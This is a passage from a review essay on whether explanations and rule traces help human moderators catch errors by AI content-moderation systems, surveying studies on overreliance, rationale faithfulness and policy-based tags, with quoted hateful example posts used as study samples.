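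Fok and Weld list 29 earlier tests of explanations and report whether the person and the system together did better than either alone. They did better together in all five tests where Fok and Weld judge that the explanation allowed verification. Of the other 24 tests, 21 showed no such gain, and in the remaining three, people did as well when given only the system's answer and confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and they list none of the explanations as rule-based.

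Better evidence comes from experiments that varied how much effort checking took. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. When the AI was wrong, the route it drew went through a wall.

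Highlighting the route reduced overreliance and raised accuracy on large mazes (50 squares by 50), but made no clear difference to overreliance on small and medium ones. Writing the same route out in words ("left, up, right") did no better than giving no explanation, because participants had to map each step onto the maze. Overreliance also fell when the reward for a correct answer rose from one cent to fifty. In one version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and average overreliance dropped to zero, though only 15 people saw that version.

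Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice about effort. In a simplified form of their argument, a person checks an answer if

p × B > k,

where p is the perceived chance that the answer is wrong, B is the benefit of catching the error, and k is the effort of checking. This assumes that a check always finds the error. If a system displays 70% confidence and the person believes it, p is 0.3. At 97%, p is only 0.03, so checking has to be ten times cheaper to seem worthwhile. Explanations therefore have to save more effort to expose a confident error than an uncertain one.

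Errors were unusually easy to recognise in the maze studies because every wrong answer came with a visibly illegal route, whereas people can recognise a wrong leaf judgement only by comparing it with the post.

*Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) used a more realistic task. The system used Wikipedia passages to answer factual questions that people had typed into Google, and it was wrong half the time. The researchers assigned 75 crowdworkers to each of seven conditions and asked them to accept or reject 40 answers. Accepting a correct answer earned 15 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost the same amount.

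People who heard only the answer and the system's confidence accepted 40% of the wrong answers. Hearing the sentence the answer came from reduced this to 34%. People who read the evidence on screen accepted 32% with a single sentence and 30% with a whole paragraph. The fall from 40% to 34% is the fairest measure of what the evidence added, because both groups listened instead of reading. People given evidence also accepted more of the correct answers, so they had not simply become more suspicious.

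The gain may somewhat overstate how much explanations help, because González and colleagues removed questions that the system answered correctly but with evidence that did not support the answer. A careful reader might have rejected those correct answers.

Even with evidence, people accepted about a third of the wrong answers, and they often made mistakes on the same questions. In most of these, the passage made the answer sound plausible without confirming it. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua and cited a passage saying that he was a Portuguese priest and friar. The passage did not mention adoption, but many people accepted the answer. Explanations helped overall in this experiment, but in these cases they made wrong answers more persuasive, as the sceptics argue.

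González and colleagues suggest that evidence helped because a single good passage can settle a factual question. Judging the tone of a review is different because a complaint may follow a passage of praise and reverse the verdict. Moderation is often like judging a review. The uncle's post does contain the words "migrants are vermin", but finding them doesn't settle whether the post breaks the rules.

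### Whether a moderator can check a rule trace

A rule trace makes only some moderation decisions easier to verify. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes between remedies for overreliance that make people consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the system. A trace can do both if each leaf judgement points to something in the post. From the line "quotes the comparison to condemn it: no", the moderator can see both what the system concluded and what to check in the text.

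How much effort this saves depends on how much there is to read. The uncle's post is ten words long, so a moderator can read it about as quickly as the trace. If traces help by saving effort, this one should make little difference, as with the small mazes, unless it raises a question the moderator would have overlooked. A decision to quarantine a subreddit is more like a large maze, because the trace spares an administrator from reading all the other comments.

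Wrongful removals are also easier to check than missed violations. The system could remove the uncle's post only if all three conditions in the rule held, so one wrong line in the trace is enough to undo the removal, provided that no other rule applies. If the system leaves up a hateful post because it fails to recognise the name of a protected group, a moderator who spots this mistake still has to check the remaining conditions before removing the post. On a platform with 20 rules for removal, a full trace for a post that stays up must show at least one failed condition for each rule. Carton and colleagues found that people seldom question a blank. A trace replaces the blank with lines that somebody could dispute, but there may be too many to read.

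Some leaf judgements cannot be checked against the post. Whether an insult is a joke between friends may depend on earlier conversations, and reasonable people may differ on whether a comparison is dehumanising. Fok and Weld distinguish tasks with a demonstrably correct answer, such as mathematical puzzles, from tasks that call for a judgement, a distinction they take from research on group decisions. A written policy makes moderation somewhat more like the first kind, because it gives moderators shared conditions and terms to argue from. When they disagree about whether a condition holds, the trace shows where they disagree but not who is right.

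Fok and Weld also dispute that accepting a wrong answer is always a mistake on the person's part. If a system is usually more accurate than the moderator, accepting its decision is the better choice, even though some of its decisions will be wrong. In Hu's tests, 4.4% of the confident half of Qwen2.5-32B's decisions were wrong. A moderator who judges 90% of such posts correctly without help would do better to accept every one of those decisions than to rely on their own judgement, but would then catch none of the errors. A trace improves on accepting every decision only if it gives the moderator a reason to doubt the wrong ones in particular.

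## Whether the stated rules are the real reasons, and which errors they show

A moderator can find the flaw in a system's reasoning only if the explanation on the screen shows the reasoning the system used. Suppose the notice for the uncle's post reads "Removed: compares a protected group to something less than human." A program could have produced that notice by checking explicit conditions and finding that they held. Another program could have used a neural network to reach a verdict, then looked for a rule that fitted the post. A language model could also have read the policy, written a few sentences citing that clause and given a label. The notice would look the same in all three cases, but only the program that checked the conditions would have produced a rule trace.

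Whether the stated rule produced the decision matters when a moderator disagrees. In a rule trace, correcting a false line either changes the decision or shows which other lines still support it. If a program chose the rule after the decision was made, a moderator can refute the rule without changing what produced the decision. An easily checked explanation may still help with a single decision even if it doesn't reflect the system's reasoning, as Fok and Weld argue, but preventing the mistake from recurring requires changing what caused it.

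### A rule found after the verdict

Clarke, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Rule By Example*, combined simple word rules with neural networks to detect hate speech. One such rule fires on any text that contains "women" and either "hate" or "loathe". Each rule comes with at least one exemplar, a text on which it fires correctly. The program handles a new text in four steps:

1. It finds the rules that fire on the text and collects their exemplars. If no rule fires, it picks exemplars at random.
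2. One neural network converts the exemplars into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same with the text.
3. The program compares the two lists and marks the text as hateful if they are similar enough.
4. For a text it has marked as hateful, it searches for the rules that fire and for the nearest exemplars, and displays them.

The rules influence the verdict but don't settle it. In training, the networks learn to keep harmless texts, even those that match a rule, away from the exemplars, which produces the gain in accuracy. On Wikipedia comments, only 16% of the flags from a list of 2,957 offensive terms were right (a precision of 0.16). With the same list, one version of the combined system reached 0.51, but only by letting through many texts that matched a rule. A moderator who confirms that the displayed rule fits the text therefore still doesn't know whether the decision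 is right.

One printed example shows a comment complaining about the number of gay people on a show, flagged under the rule that the text contains "so" and "gay". The comment may well deserve its flag, but the "so" comes from "so many", and the same rule would match "I'm so happy for my gay brother." Clarke and colleagues expect such displays to help users understand predictions and adjust the rules, but they report no test with users.

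### A policy cited by a language model

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two language models that platforms can download to apply their own policies. The platform supplies its policy and a post, and the model writes a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning in ordinary sentences, before labeling the post. A moderator can read this reasoning and see which clause the model cites.

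OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was supposed to interpret. The company did not train the models to make their reasoning look a particular way, because it considers it critical to understand how they reach their labels. The labels themselves are often wrong in harder cases. In an internal test with several policies at once, the larger model got every label right for 46.3% of texts, slightly more than the 43.2% of the much larger GPT-5-thinking. That figure sounds worse than it is. With five policies, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only about 47% of the time. (OpenAI does not give the number of policies.)

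The report includes no test of whether the reasoning determines the label. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) examined that question in similar models that screen text for safety. When the researchers had a model write its reasoning again, the verdict almost never changed. They also trained the same base model to give a verdict without reasoning, and it was just as accurate. They conclude that the verdict is effectively fixed before the model writes its reasoning.

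The repeated verdicts are weaker evidence than they look, because ten good moderators might also agree on a clear case and word their reasons differently, without having made those reasons up. The training result is stronger evidence, although *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* says that current benchmarks may be too easy to reward reasoning. A better test would be to edit the model's reasoning, for example by inserting "the writer quotes the comparison in order to condemn it". If the model still removed the post, that would show that the written reasons do not control the label.

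*ConsisGuard* (2026) separates two requirements: the reasoning must apply the policy correctly, and the decision must follow from the reasoning. In the uncle's case, a model might overlook the exception for quotation, and a moderator who knows the policy could notice the error. Or it might acknowledge that the writer condemns the remark but remove the post anyway, and any careful reader could notice the contradiction. If the reasoning is sound and agrees with the label but played no part in producing it, nothing on the screen shows this.

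*HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) proposes a more direct check on free-text rationales. The method masks the words that a rationale quotes from the post and measures how much the model's probability of "hateful" changes. If the model called the post hateful and the probability hardly changes, the quoted words did not drive the decision. On one English dataset, faithfulness scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) averaged 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.20 for Mistral-7B, both now old models.

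A rationale can pass this check and still leave out the words that make the decision wrong, just as highlighting can. For example, a rationale that quoted only "migrants are vermin" from the uncle's post would probably score well.

### A criminal statute as a tree

A platform can also limit a language model to small questions and compute the verdict from its answers. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) tests this approach on § 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, which makes incitement to hatred a crime. Rulemapping began as a way for lawyers to draw a statute as a tree without writing code. Each leaf is a question about the case, and each node above combines the answers below it, usually with AND or OR.

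In the version with a language model, an expert annotates each leaf with short notes drawn from legal commentaries and court decisions. For each leaf, the model reads the post and the notes and answers yes or no. Ordinary software then works upwards from the leaves to the verdict. The completed tree is a rule trace because the verdict follows entirely from those answers.

For the first variant of the offence, the top of the tree is:

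attacking action AND suited to disturb the public peace AND protected target

An attacking action is either incitement to hatred or a call for violent or arbitrary measures. A protected target is a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, a section of the population, or an individual the writer attacks for belonging to one of these.

von Cossel works through a real post by hand. It calls "German potatoes" a degenerate subhuman race that deserves to be wiped out and replaced. "Potato" is derogatory slang for an ethnic German.

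| Required element | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking action | Yes | The post calls for violence |
| Protected target | Yes | Germans are a national group, and at about 90% of residents they are also a section of the population |
| Suited to disturb the public peace | No | As the majority, Germans do not face a realistic threat of exclusion |

Since all three elements are necessary, the single "no" defeats the charge. The post is not punishable under this provision.

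This trace would be hard for most moderators to check. Someone who assumes that the law protects only minorities might wrongly object to the second line. The third line decides the case, but moderators can't check it by rereading the post because the answer comes from a legal commentary. Von Cossel calls this a contested boundary case. In the automated version, the leaf returns only "no", so the moderator would also need to see the expert's notes to know what to dispute.

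### How accurate the trees were

The main benchmark consists of 868 German posts on which two lay annotators agreed, only a small minority of them punishable. For comparison, the same models were given a long prompt containing the statute, the definitions and the logical relations between the elements, with instructions to go through the elements one by one. A model's final label did not have to match its findings on the elements. Recall is the share of punishable posts that the system finds.

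| Model | Tree: precision | Tree: recall | Prompt: precision | Prompt: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| o1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

von Cossel bases his headline comparison on the first three models. With the tree, their precision was 0.80 to 0.86 and their recall 0.82 to 0.89. With prompting, precision was 0.34 to 0.49. Mistral Large missed almost a third of the punishable posts when prompted. GPT-4o and o1 found nearly all of them but made about two wrong flags for each correct one. He attributes the wrong flags to models treating offensive posts as illegal ones. Many flagged Holocaust denial, for example, which a separate subsection of § 130 covers, although the task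 concerned only § 130(1).

This is decent evidence that a model can read the right rules, discuss them in order and still give a label that the rules don't support. But unlike the prompt, the tree computed the label and asked about each element separately, with notes for that element alone. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. An author also spent four to five hours refining the tree on about 50 other posts, and von Cossel describes no comparable effort for the prompts.

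The tree did not help every model. With it, GPT-5 mini found only 14% of the punishable posts, and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI used to make the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model, found half.

Precision was also lower on a set of 102 posts labelled by a single legal expert, who judged nine of them punishable. With the tree, GPT-4o caught eight of the nine and wrongly flagged five other posts. With the long prompt, it caught all nine but wrongly flagged 22 others. Von Cossel suspects that the expert's set contains more borderline cases, because the larger benchmark leaves out posts on which the lay annotators disagreed.

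Five of the 13 flags were wrong (38%), though with so few flags the true rate could plausibly be from about 18% to 65%. A moderator reviewing these flags would see errors far more often than in a typical queue of confident decisions. An explanation that makes people more willing to overrule the system would therefore do less damage here.

von Cossel belongs to the Rulemapping Group in Berlin as well as to a Max Planck Institute, and the experiments used proprietary software. He has published the labels for every post so that others can check the scores. He also argues that a visible tree keeps people in control and makes decisions easy to inspect, but he reports no test in which reviewers used one to find wrong decisions. The figures describe the accuracy of the software, not of anyone reading its traces.

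### When every condition must hold

Some of the missed posts follow from the logic of the tree. One wrong "no" on a required element clears a post, however strong the other evidence is. Suppose that three elements are necessary and the model recognises each of them 95% of the time when it is present. If its mistakes are independent, it recognises all three in

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857

of punishable posts, so recall is about 86%. With five required elements it would be 77%. If the mistakes always fell on the same posts, recall would stay at 95%.

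The same calculation can be used to estimate how often a model recognised each element from its overall recall. If there were three equally difficult elements, GPT-4o's recall of 0.84 would mean it recognised each about 94% of the time, and GPT-5 mini's 0.14 would mean about 52%. These estimates are rough because the benchmark used a somewhat finer tree than the one above, but they show that differences between models on single questions can become larger in the verdict.

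An OR node is less likely to miss a violation. If a post both incites hatred and calls for violence, the model needs to recognise only one of the two. If it recognises each 95% of the time, it misses both in just 0.25% of cases. But the second condition also adds another chance of a wrong "yes".

Requiring a post to contain all three elements helps prevent wrongful flags, but it gives less protection to harmless posts that contain some of them. Suppose the model wrongly marks an absent element as present 10% of the time and correctly marks a present one 95% of the time. It then flags 0.1% of posts that lack all three elements (0.1³) and 9% of posts that lack only one (0.95² × 0.1), a rate 90 times as high.

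The uncle's post is a near miss of this kind, since only the condition about quotation keeps it from breaking the rule. In such cases the trace has one false line, so the error is very easy to correct. But the other lines are true, and a moderator who checks them first may take them as confirmation that the decision is right.

### Which errors leave a mark

Wrong leaf judgements are only one source of wrong decisions. The trace gives a reader much less help with the others.

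| Source of the error | What the trace contains | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong leaf judgement | A line that conflicts with the post | Anyone who can judge the post on that point |
| Badly written rule | Correct lines and a wrong result | Someone who knows what the policy intends |
| Missing rule | Nothing about the rule | Someone who thinks of it unprompted |
| Missing context | A line that fits the post as it appears | Someone who knows the context |

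*RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how often models make such mistakes. The researchers split public policies from platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 small rules with 92 relations between them, then tested ten models on 2,166 image-text combinations covering nudity, dangerous behaviour and injuries. They scored the models using macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives rare labels as much weight as common ones.

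| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Identify which rules a case satisfies | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Identify how the rules relate to one another | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Judge whether there is enough information to decide | 64.5 | 88.9 |

The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since. The human figures are averages for two trained experts on part of the set.

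Identifying which rules a case satisfies means making leaf judgements. The best model on this task, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 82.8 on rules about what a post contains but only 67.4 on rules about why someone shared it. LLaVAGuard-7B, a small model trained for safety work, scored 83.7 and 35.9 respectively. "Quotes the comparison to condemn it" is a rule about purpose. Rule traces are more useful when the post itself reveals the purpose, as the uncle's does, because a person can then check the model's weakest judgements by reading the post.

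A badly written rule is harder to notice because no line in the trace is false. If the German tree had left out the condition about public peace, the post about potatoes would be classified as punishable. The trace would correctly show an attacking action and a protected target, and a reader would have to know the statute to notice the missing third condition. The risk is real, since the legal researcher who wrote the tree had not previously specialised in § 130. Von Cossel accepts that the method moves bias from the model's judgements to the design of the tree and the choice of notes.

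Even so, it is probably safer for people to write the rules and decide how they combine than to leave the combining to a model. Lu and colleagues gave models a policy and its component rules and asked how the rules affect one another. For instance, an exception for posts that condemn sexual violence overrides the ban on depicting it. The two safety-trained models scored 6.6 and 4.7 out of 100 on this task. A language model that cites a policy in its own explanation has to work out these relations itself. In Rulemapping and LiveEvents, people have set them in advance, and others can inspect them.

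A trace does not show that a rule is missing. A platform that ran only the tree for § 130(1) would leave up a post whose only offence was Holocaust denial under § 130(3). Each leaf could be right, and so could the conclusion that § 130(1) did not apply. A moderator who read the trace closely would find nothing wrong with it, because the mistake would be checking only one subsection.

Missing context misleads in a different way. The same photograph of an injury may break the rules on a children's service and be acceptable in medical teaching. In more than half of the *RuleSafe-VL* cases, the researchers deliberately left out such context, and the correct answer was that the case could not be decided yet. GPT-5.4 scored 51.7 on telling these cases from the others. Giving it the relevant rules and relations lowered its score by 3.8 points, and no model gained more than 5.5. Asking models to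 reason first helped even less, and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 4.4 points.

A leaf that permits only "yes" and "no" forces the model to guess in these cases, and the guess looks the same as a finding. Von Cossel suggests replacing the two answers with calibrated probabilities. This would help if the model were unsure whenever context was missing, but the confident errors in Yadav's data give little reason to expect that. A third answer, "cannot tell from the post", would show more clearly that context is missing. The model would still have to recognise when to use it, an ability Lu and colleagues found lacking.

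All four kinds of error can also lead to a wrong decision to keep a post, and then there may be no explanation to read. Rule By Example searches for rules to display only after it has flagged a text, and LiveEvents explains why it recommends a quarantine. A tree can also explain a decision to keep a post, because the software can answer the question at every leaf whatever the verdict. For the post about potatoes, a moderator could see from two answers of "yes" and one of "no" exactly which judgement had kept it up.

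A platform with many rules could keep such traces short by showing only the rules that failed on a single condition, since one mistaken "no" there is enough to clear a post. None of these papers tries that. It would miss posts on which the model got two required conditions wrong, and GPT-5 mini's results suggest that a weak model may do so often.

It is unknown how common each kind of error is. Von Cossel scores only the final verdicts, so we can't tell from his paper whether GPT-4o's five wrong flags came from false leaf judgements, which a careful reader might catch, or from the tree itself. He leaves diagnosing the faulty inferences behind wrong results to future work. The dataset already has human labels for 15 elements of the offence in each post, which could be used for a first attempt.

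### Ratings are not tests of error detection

Developers often evaluate the classification and treat the explanation as an extra. *Inference-Time Neurosymbolic LLM Integration for Content Moderation*, a George Washington University thesis deposited in December 2025, is typical. Its primary measures are accuracy and F1, and it reports that the system can also generate explanations. Other developers evaluate the explanations, but by asking how good they are.

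*Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for English, French and Greek that flags a text if either of two checks finds hate speech. One check looks for words from a curated list of derogatory terms and uses a language model to judge whether each match is offensive in context. The other uses a language model to judge whether the text attacks a group or its members. If both checks flag the text, a language model merges the two explanations into one. The merged text reads better, but it may no longer show that the flag had two independent grounds. A moderator who refuted one of them might then think the flag was wrong, even if the other ground still supported it.

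Eighteen volunteers from organisations that work on hate speech and digital rights, who had also labelled the texts, rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for content and fluency. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, the averages for English were 4.24 for content and 4.66 for fluency. For Greek, where a quarter of the flags were wrong, they were 3.35 and 4.12.

Liartis and colleagues link the lower content ratings partly to these wrong flags. Explanations of wrong flags were still fluent but tended to include irrelevant detail, perhaps because the case for the flag was weak. Knowledgeable readers marked them down, which is encouraging. But the volunteers were rating explanations, not deciding whether to accept a flag, and nobody judged the flags without an explanation. A moderator with less expertise or time might not notice the irrelevant detail in a fluent explanation.

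HateXScore uses a program instead of raters to score explanations. The program gives up to one point each for stating a conclusion, quoting words that affected the prediction, naming a protected group and being consistent, then averages the points. An explanation can score perfectly and still defend a questionable decision. For example, one comment says that calling someone "white trash" is an insult to styrofoam, and adds that the Klan is despicable. The dataset labels the comment as not hateful, so if the label is right, flagging it was a mistake. An explanation that called it hateful still scored 1.0, because it quoted the slur, identified white people as the target and reached a clear conclusion.

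Hu and Lee also had three experienced annotators review 600 of GPT-4o's decisions and explanations and judge whether each text was hateful. Where the model disagreed with the dataset, annotators sided with the model 74.8% of the time if the explanation scored above 0.5, and 22.7% of the time if it scored lower. Hu and Lee take this as a sign that the score helps identify doubtful labels in the dataset. That may be so, but the annotators saw the model's prediction and explanation along with the text, and no comparison group saw only the text. The difference could arise because high-scoring explanations tend to accompany correct predictions or because they persuade people to accept wrong ones.

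## What tests of policy-based explanations found

In Carton and colleagues' study, highlighting words did not help participants notice a model's mistakes, perhaps because nothing connected the words to a verdict. A moderation policy can supply that connection. An explanation might quote the rule a post broke, tag the words that broke it, or state in a sentence whom the post attacks and how. Experiments published between 2023 and 2025 tested all three approaches, but none used a rule trace, and only one recruited a platform's own moderators.

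### The text of a rule and the parts of a rule

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested whether explanations make professional moderators faster. The participants were 25 Snapchat moderators, none of them new hires. Each judged 2,400 English posts, about twelve hours' work at their average pace, with 800 posts in each of three settings:

- the post alone
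- the post with the text of the policy rule it supposedly broke
- the post with tags on the words that supposedly broke the rule

For the post "immigrants are parasites", the second setting would add a sentence about content that targets people for a protected characteristic by comparing them to insects. Calabrese and colleagues call this a generic explanation because every post that broke the rule would get the same sentence. The third setting adds a structured explanation, which tags "immigrants" as both the target and a protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

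The posts and tags came from PLEAD, a dataset of 3,535 posts that Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022) introduced in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*. They broke a hate speech policy into intents, such as dehumanisation or threats, and slots, such as the target. A post in PLEAD counts as hateful only if it has all the tags that a rule requires and no tag showing that the writer rejects the hateful content. For dehumanisation, the rule is roughly:

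target AND protected characteristic AND dehumanising comparison AND NOT negative stance

This rule is nearly the same as the one in the example of the uncle who called migrants vermin. The moderators saw the tags but not the formula that combines them.

People wrote the tags because the best available model for producing them had an F1 score of only about 53%. Calabrese and colleagues argued that testing explanations that were wrong half the time could not show how useful correct ones are. The experiment therefore measured how useful good tags are, rather than how useful the tags that software could produce in 2024 would be.

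| | Policy rule | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Change in time per post | +0.02 s (p = 0.94) | −1.34 s (p < 0.001) |
| Moderators who became significantly faster | 20% | 36% |
| Moderators who became significantly slower | 28% | 12% |
| Used the explanation consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Used it only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
| Ignored it | 12% | 8% |
| Preferred this setting | 8% | 84% |

Moderators averaged 18.14 seconds per post, so the tags saved them 7.4% of that time, or about 18 minutes over 800 posts. The saving may be slightly larger in routine use, because all three moderators who were slower with tags had used them first, while still getting used to posts unlike those they normally review.

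The policy text had no effect, probably because these moderators already knew the policy. The tags showed them which words in the post were at issue, which they didn't know in advance. But highlighting can do that too, and it also saved time in Carton and colleagues' experiment. Calabrese and colleagues didn't test highlighting without labels, so they can't say how much of the time saved came from linking the words to the policy.

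### Whether the labels on the tags matter

*Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza et al., 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of the tags' content by comparing them with random tags. The study asked 100 people, recruited through Clickworker, an online marketplace for small jobs, to decide whether posts were hate speech. Each person judged about 63 posts. The ethics statement describes the participants as professional moderators, but the recruitment method suggests they were crowdworkers.

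Intent tags marked words as derogation, a threat, incitement to a hate crime, a negative comparison or general animosity. Group tags marked mentions of a social group, including slurs. Unlike PLEAD's tags, these were machine-generated. GPT-4o wrote tags to train a smaller model, which then tagged the posts in the experiment.

| Setting | Accuracy | Seconds per post |
|---|---|---|
| Post alone | 67% | 27.0 |
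| Intent tags | 79% | 33.3 |
| Random intent tags | 66% | 38.3 |
| Group tags | 68% | 34.1 |
| Random group tags | 64% | 39.5 |
| Model's probability | 71% | 31.8 |
| Random probability | 67% | 33.7 |

Intent tags raised people's accuracy by 12 percentage points, while random tags left it almost unchanged. This is good evidence that people used the meaning of the tags and weren't just reading more carefully because something was marked. Group tags hardly helped, which makes sense because a post has to mention a group whether it insults or defends it. The word "migrants" would get the same tag in an insult and in a criticism of that insult.

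The participants also rated how certain the model seemed when they saw its probability, giving an average of 3.08 out of 5 for real probabilities and 3.12 for random ones. If people cannot tell real probabilities from random ones, a high probability gives them little help in deciding which posts to check.

Unlike the Snapchat moderators, these participants took longer with tags than without them. They were probably less familiar with the rules, and each tag gave them something to think about.

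The measured gain may somewhat overstate how much the tags help. Five senior moderators chose the posts from a dataset that already contained the tags, and they may have favoured posts on which the tags made sense. An intent tag such as "derogation" also comes close to labelling the whole post hateful.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from correcting the system's mistakes, because Carvallo and colleagues do not separate the posts the classifier got wrong from those it got right. The classifier used for comparison was right on 70% of the posts. The rise in people's accuracy from 67% to 79% could mean that they did 40 points better on the posts it got wrong and no better on the rest (0.12/0.30), or 17 points better on the posts it got right and no better on its errors (0.12/0.70).

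People with intent tags were right on 79% of posts and the classifier on 70%. Even if those people were right on every post the classifier got right, they must also have been right on at least 30% of the posts it got wrong, because (0.79 − 0.70)/0.30 = 0.30. For people without tags, the minimum is zero. The answers of people with tags therefore did not simply match the classifier's verdicts, but they had not seen those verdicts, so this result does not measure overreliance.

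### Saying what a post implies

Tags can mark only words that are in the post, so they cannot mark insults that are only implied. *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested free-text rationales that name the targeted group and the stereotype a post implies. For example, one post tells someone that an object is too heavy for them and that they should get "one of the boys" to carry it out. The rationale names women as the target and gives the implied stereotype that they are physically weak. For a harmless post that looks offensive, the rationale explains why it is harmless, as in "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate".

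The preprint *BiasX* (2023) reports an experiment that assigned 454 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to four conditions. The workers first completed four rounds of training and had to label two easy posts correctly. They then chose among four actions, from allowing a post to blocking it, for each of 30 posts. Ten posts were easy. A toxicity classifier had misclassified the other 20, which the researchers agreed were hard but had a clear answer. Ten of these were subtly toxic, and ten were harmless but looked toxic.

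| Accuracy across the four actions | Hard toxic | Hard harmless | Easy | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% | 61.8% |
| Target group only | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% | 61.7% |
| Machine-written rationale | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 61.8% |
| Expert-written rationale | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% | 66.5% |

Rationales written by experts (two of the researchers) improved accuracy by 7.2 points on hard toxic posts and 7.7 points on hard harmless ones. GPT-3.5's rationales made no difference overall. On the two hard sets, accuracy rose by 2.4 points and fell by 2.1 with GPT-3.5's rationales. These changes could easily be chance, since each is only about one standard error with ten posts and roughly 113 people per condition.

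Zhang and colleagues do not mention showing participants a separate system decision, but participants could infer one from the rationale. A rationale that named a group and a stereotype implied that the post was toxic, and one that put "N/A" for the group implied that it was harmless. Participants given expert-written rationales therefore effectively saw the right answer for every post. Their gain shows that a good rationale can help someone understand a difficult post, but those rationales contained no errors for them to detect.

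They did not accept the reasons automatically, either. When Zhang and colleagues merged the four actions into "toxic" and "not toxic", these participants were right on only 64.1% of the hard toxic posts, so they rejected a correct rationale more than a third of the time. This is evidence against sceptics' worry that people will believe any plausible explanation.

GPT-3.5 wrote both the group names in the second condition and the full rationales in the third, so the third condition mainly added the implied stereotype or the reason a post was harmless. Overall accuracy was 61.7% with the group alone and 61.8% with the full rationale. A more accurate explanation helped, but a longer one of the same quality brought no clear benefit. All three kinds of explanation raised the median time per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15.

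### When the explanation is wrong

Only 60% of GPT-3.5's rationales for the hard toxic posts were accurate. One of these posts joked that eharmony, a dating site, and ancestry, a genealogy site, "are the same website" in Alabama, implying that people there marry their relatives. GPT-3.5 named no target and wrote that the post made a joke about two unrelated websites. Of the participants who saw this rationale, 39.8% judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation and 60.0% of those who saw an expert's.

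The researchers picked the Alabama joke as an example, but the averages suggest it was not unusual. Across the ten hard toxic posts, people given GPT-3.5's rationales were 7.7 points less accurate at judging whether a post was toxic than people given expert-written ones. If GPT-3.5's six accurate rationales were as helpful as the experts', the other four must have lowered accuracy by about 19 points on average (7.7/0.4), close to the 20-point difference for the Alabama joke.

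Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 gave accurate rationales for 80% of these posts. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, which would reduce the number of misleading rationales but not necessarily make the remaining ones less misleading.

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, deliberately produced wrong explanations by having GPT-3 explain both why each of 100 tweets was hateful and why it was not. One of the two explanations therefore always contradicted the tweet's label. Some explanations were short and direct, while others went through the tweet step by step. Across all conditions, 2,400 people took part, and three different people rated each tweet with each explanation from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful).

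| Change in average rating | Tweets labelled not hateful | Tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Average without explanation | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Short explanation, right label | −0.43 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Short explanation, wrong label | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Step-by-step explanation, right label | −0.47 | +0.43 |
| Step-by-step explanation, wrong label | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.15 (not significant) |

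The short explanations for the wrong label moved ratings at least as far as those for the right one, which supports the sceptical view. The step-by-step explanations had a significant effect only when they supported the right label. This is encouraging for rule traces, which also set out a decision in steps, although GPT-3 wrote its steps in ordinary prose and no program computed a verdict from them.

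Wang and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step arguments for the wrong label were too convoluted to convince anyone, but their own ratings do not quite fit this. For tweets labelled hateful, people rated the step-by-step arguments that the tweet was harmless as more persuasive than the short ones (2.79 versus 2.33 out of 5), yet the short ones changed their judgements more. An explanation may influence people even if they do not find it persuasive, which is another reason not to treat ratings as a test of error detection.

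The best-known result from this experiment is that explanations caused people to misclassify about 20% of tweets, but some of those cases were probably chance disagreements between raters. Wang and colleagues counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority of three raters who saw an explanation disagreed with the majority of three others who had not seen one. If each rater has a 79% chance of choosing the more common verdict, two such panels will differ on about 20% of tweets even without explanations. Some disagreement of this kind is likely because half the tweets had already divided their original annotators. The shifts in average ratings are better evidence that explanations persuaded people.

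When people saw short arguments for both labels side by side, the average ratings moved by no more than 0.02.

### What the Snapchat moderators did with wrong tags

Calabrese and colleagues also included mistakes, which they made by editing PLEAD's tags and then checking by hand that the results were plausible. In each setting:

- 80% of posts were violations with correct explanations
- 10% were violations with wrong explanations
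- 10% were harmless posts with explanations that presented them as violations

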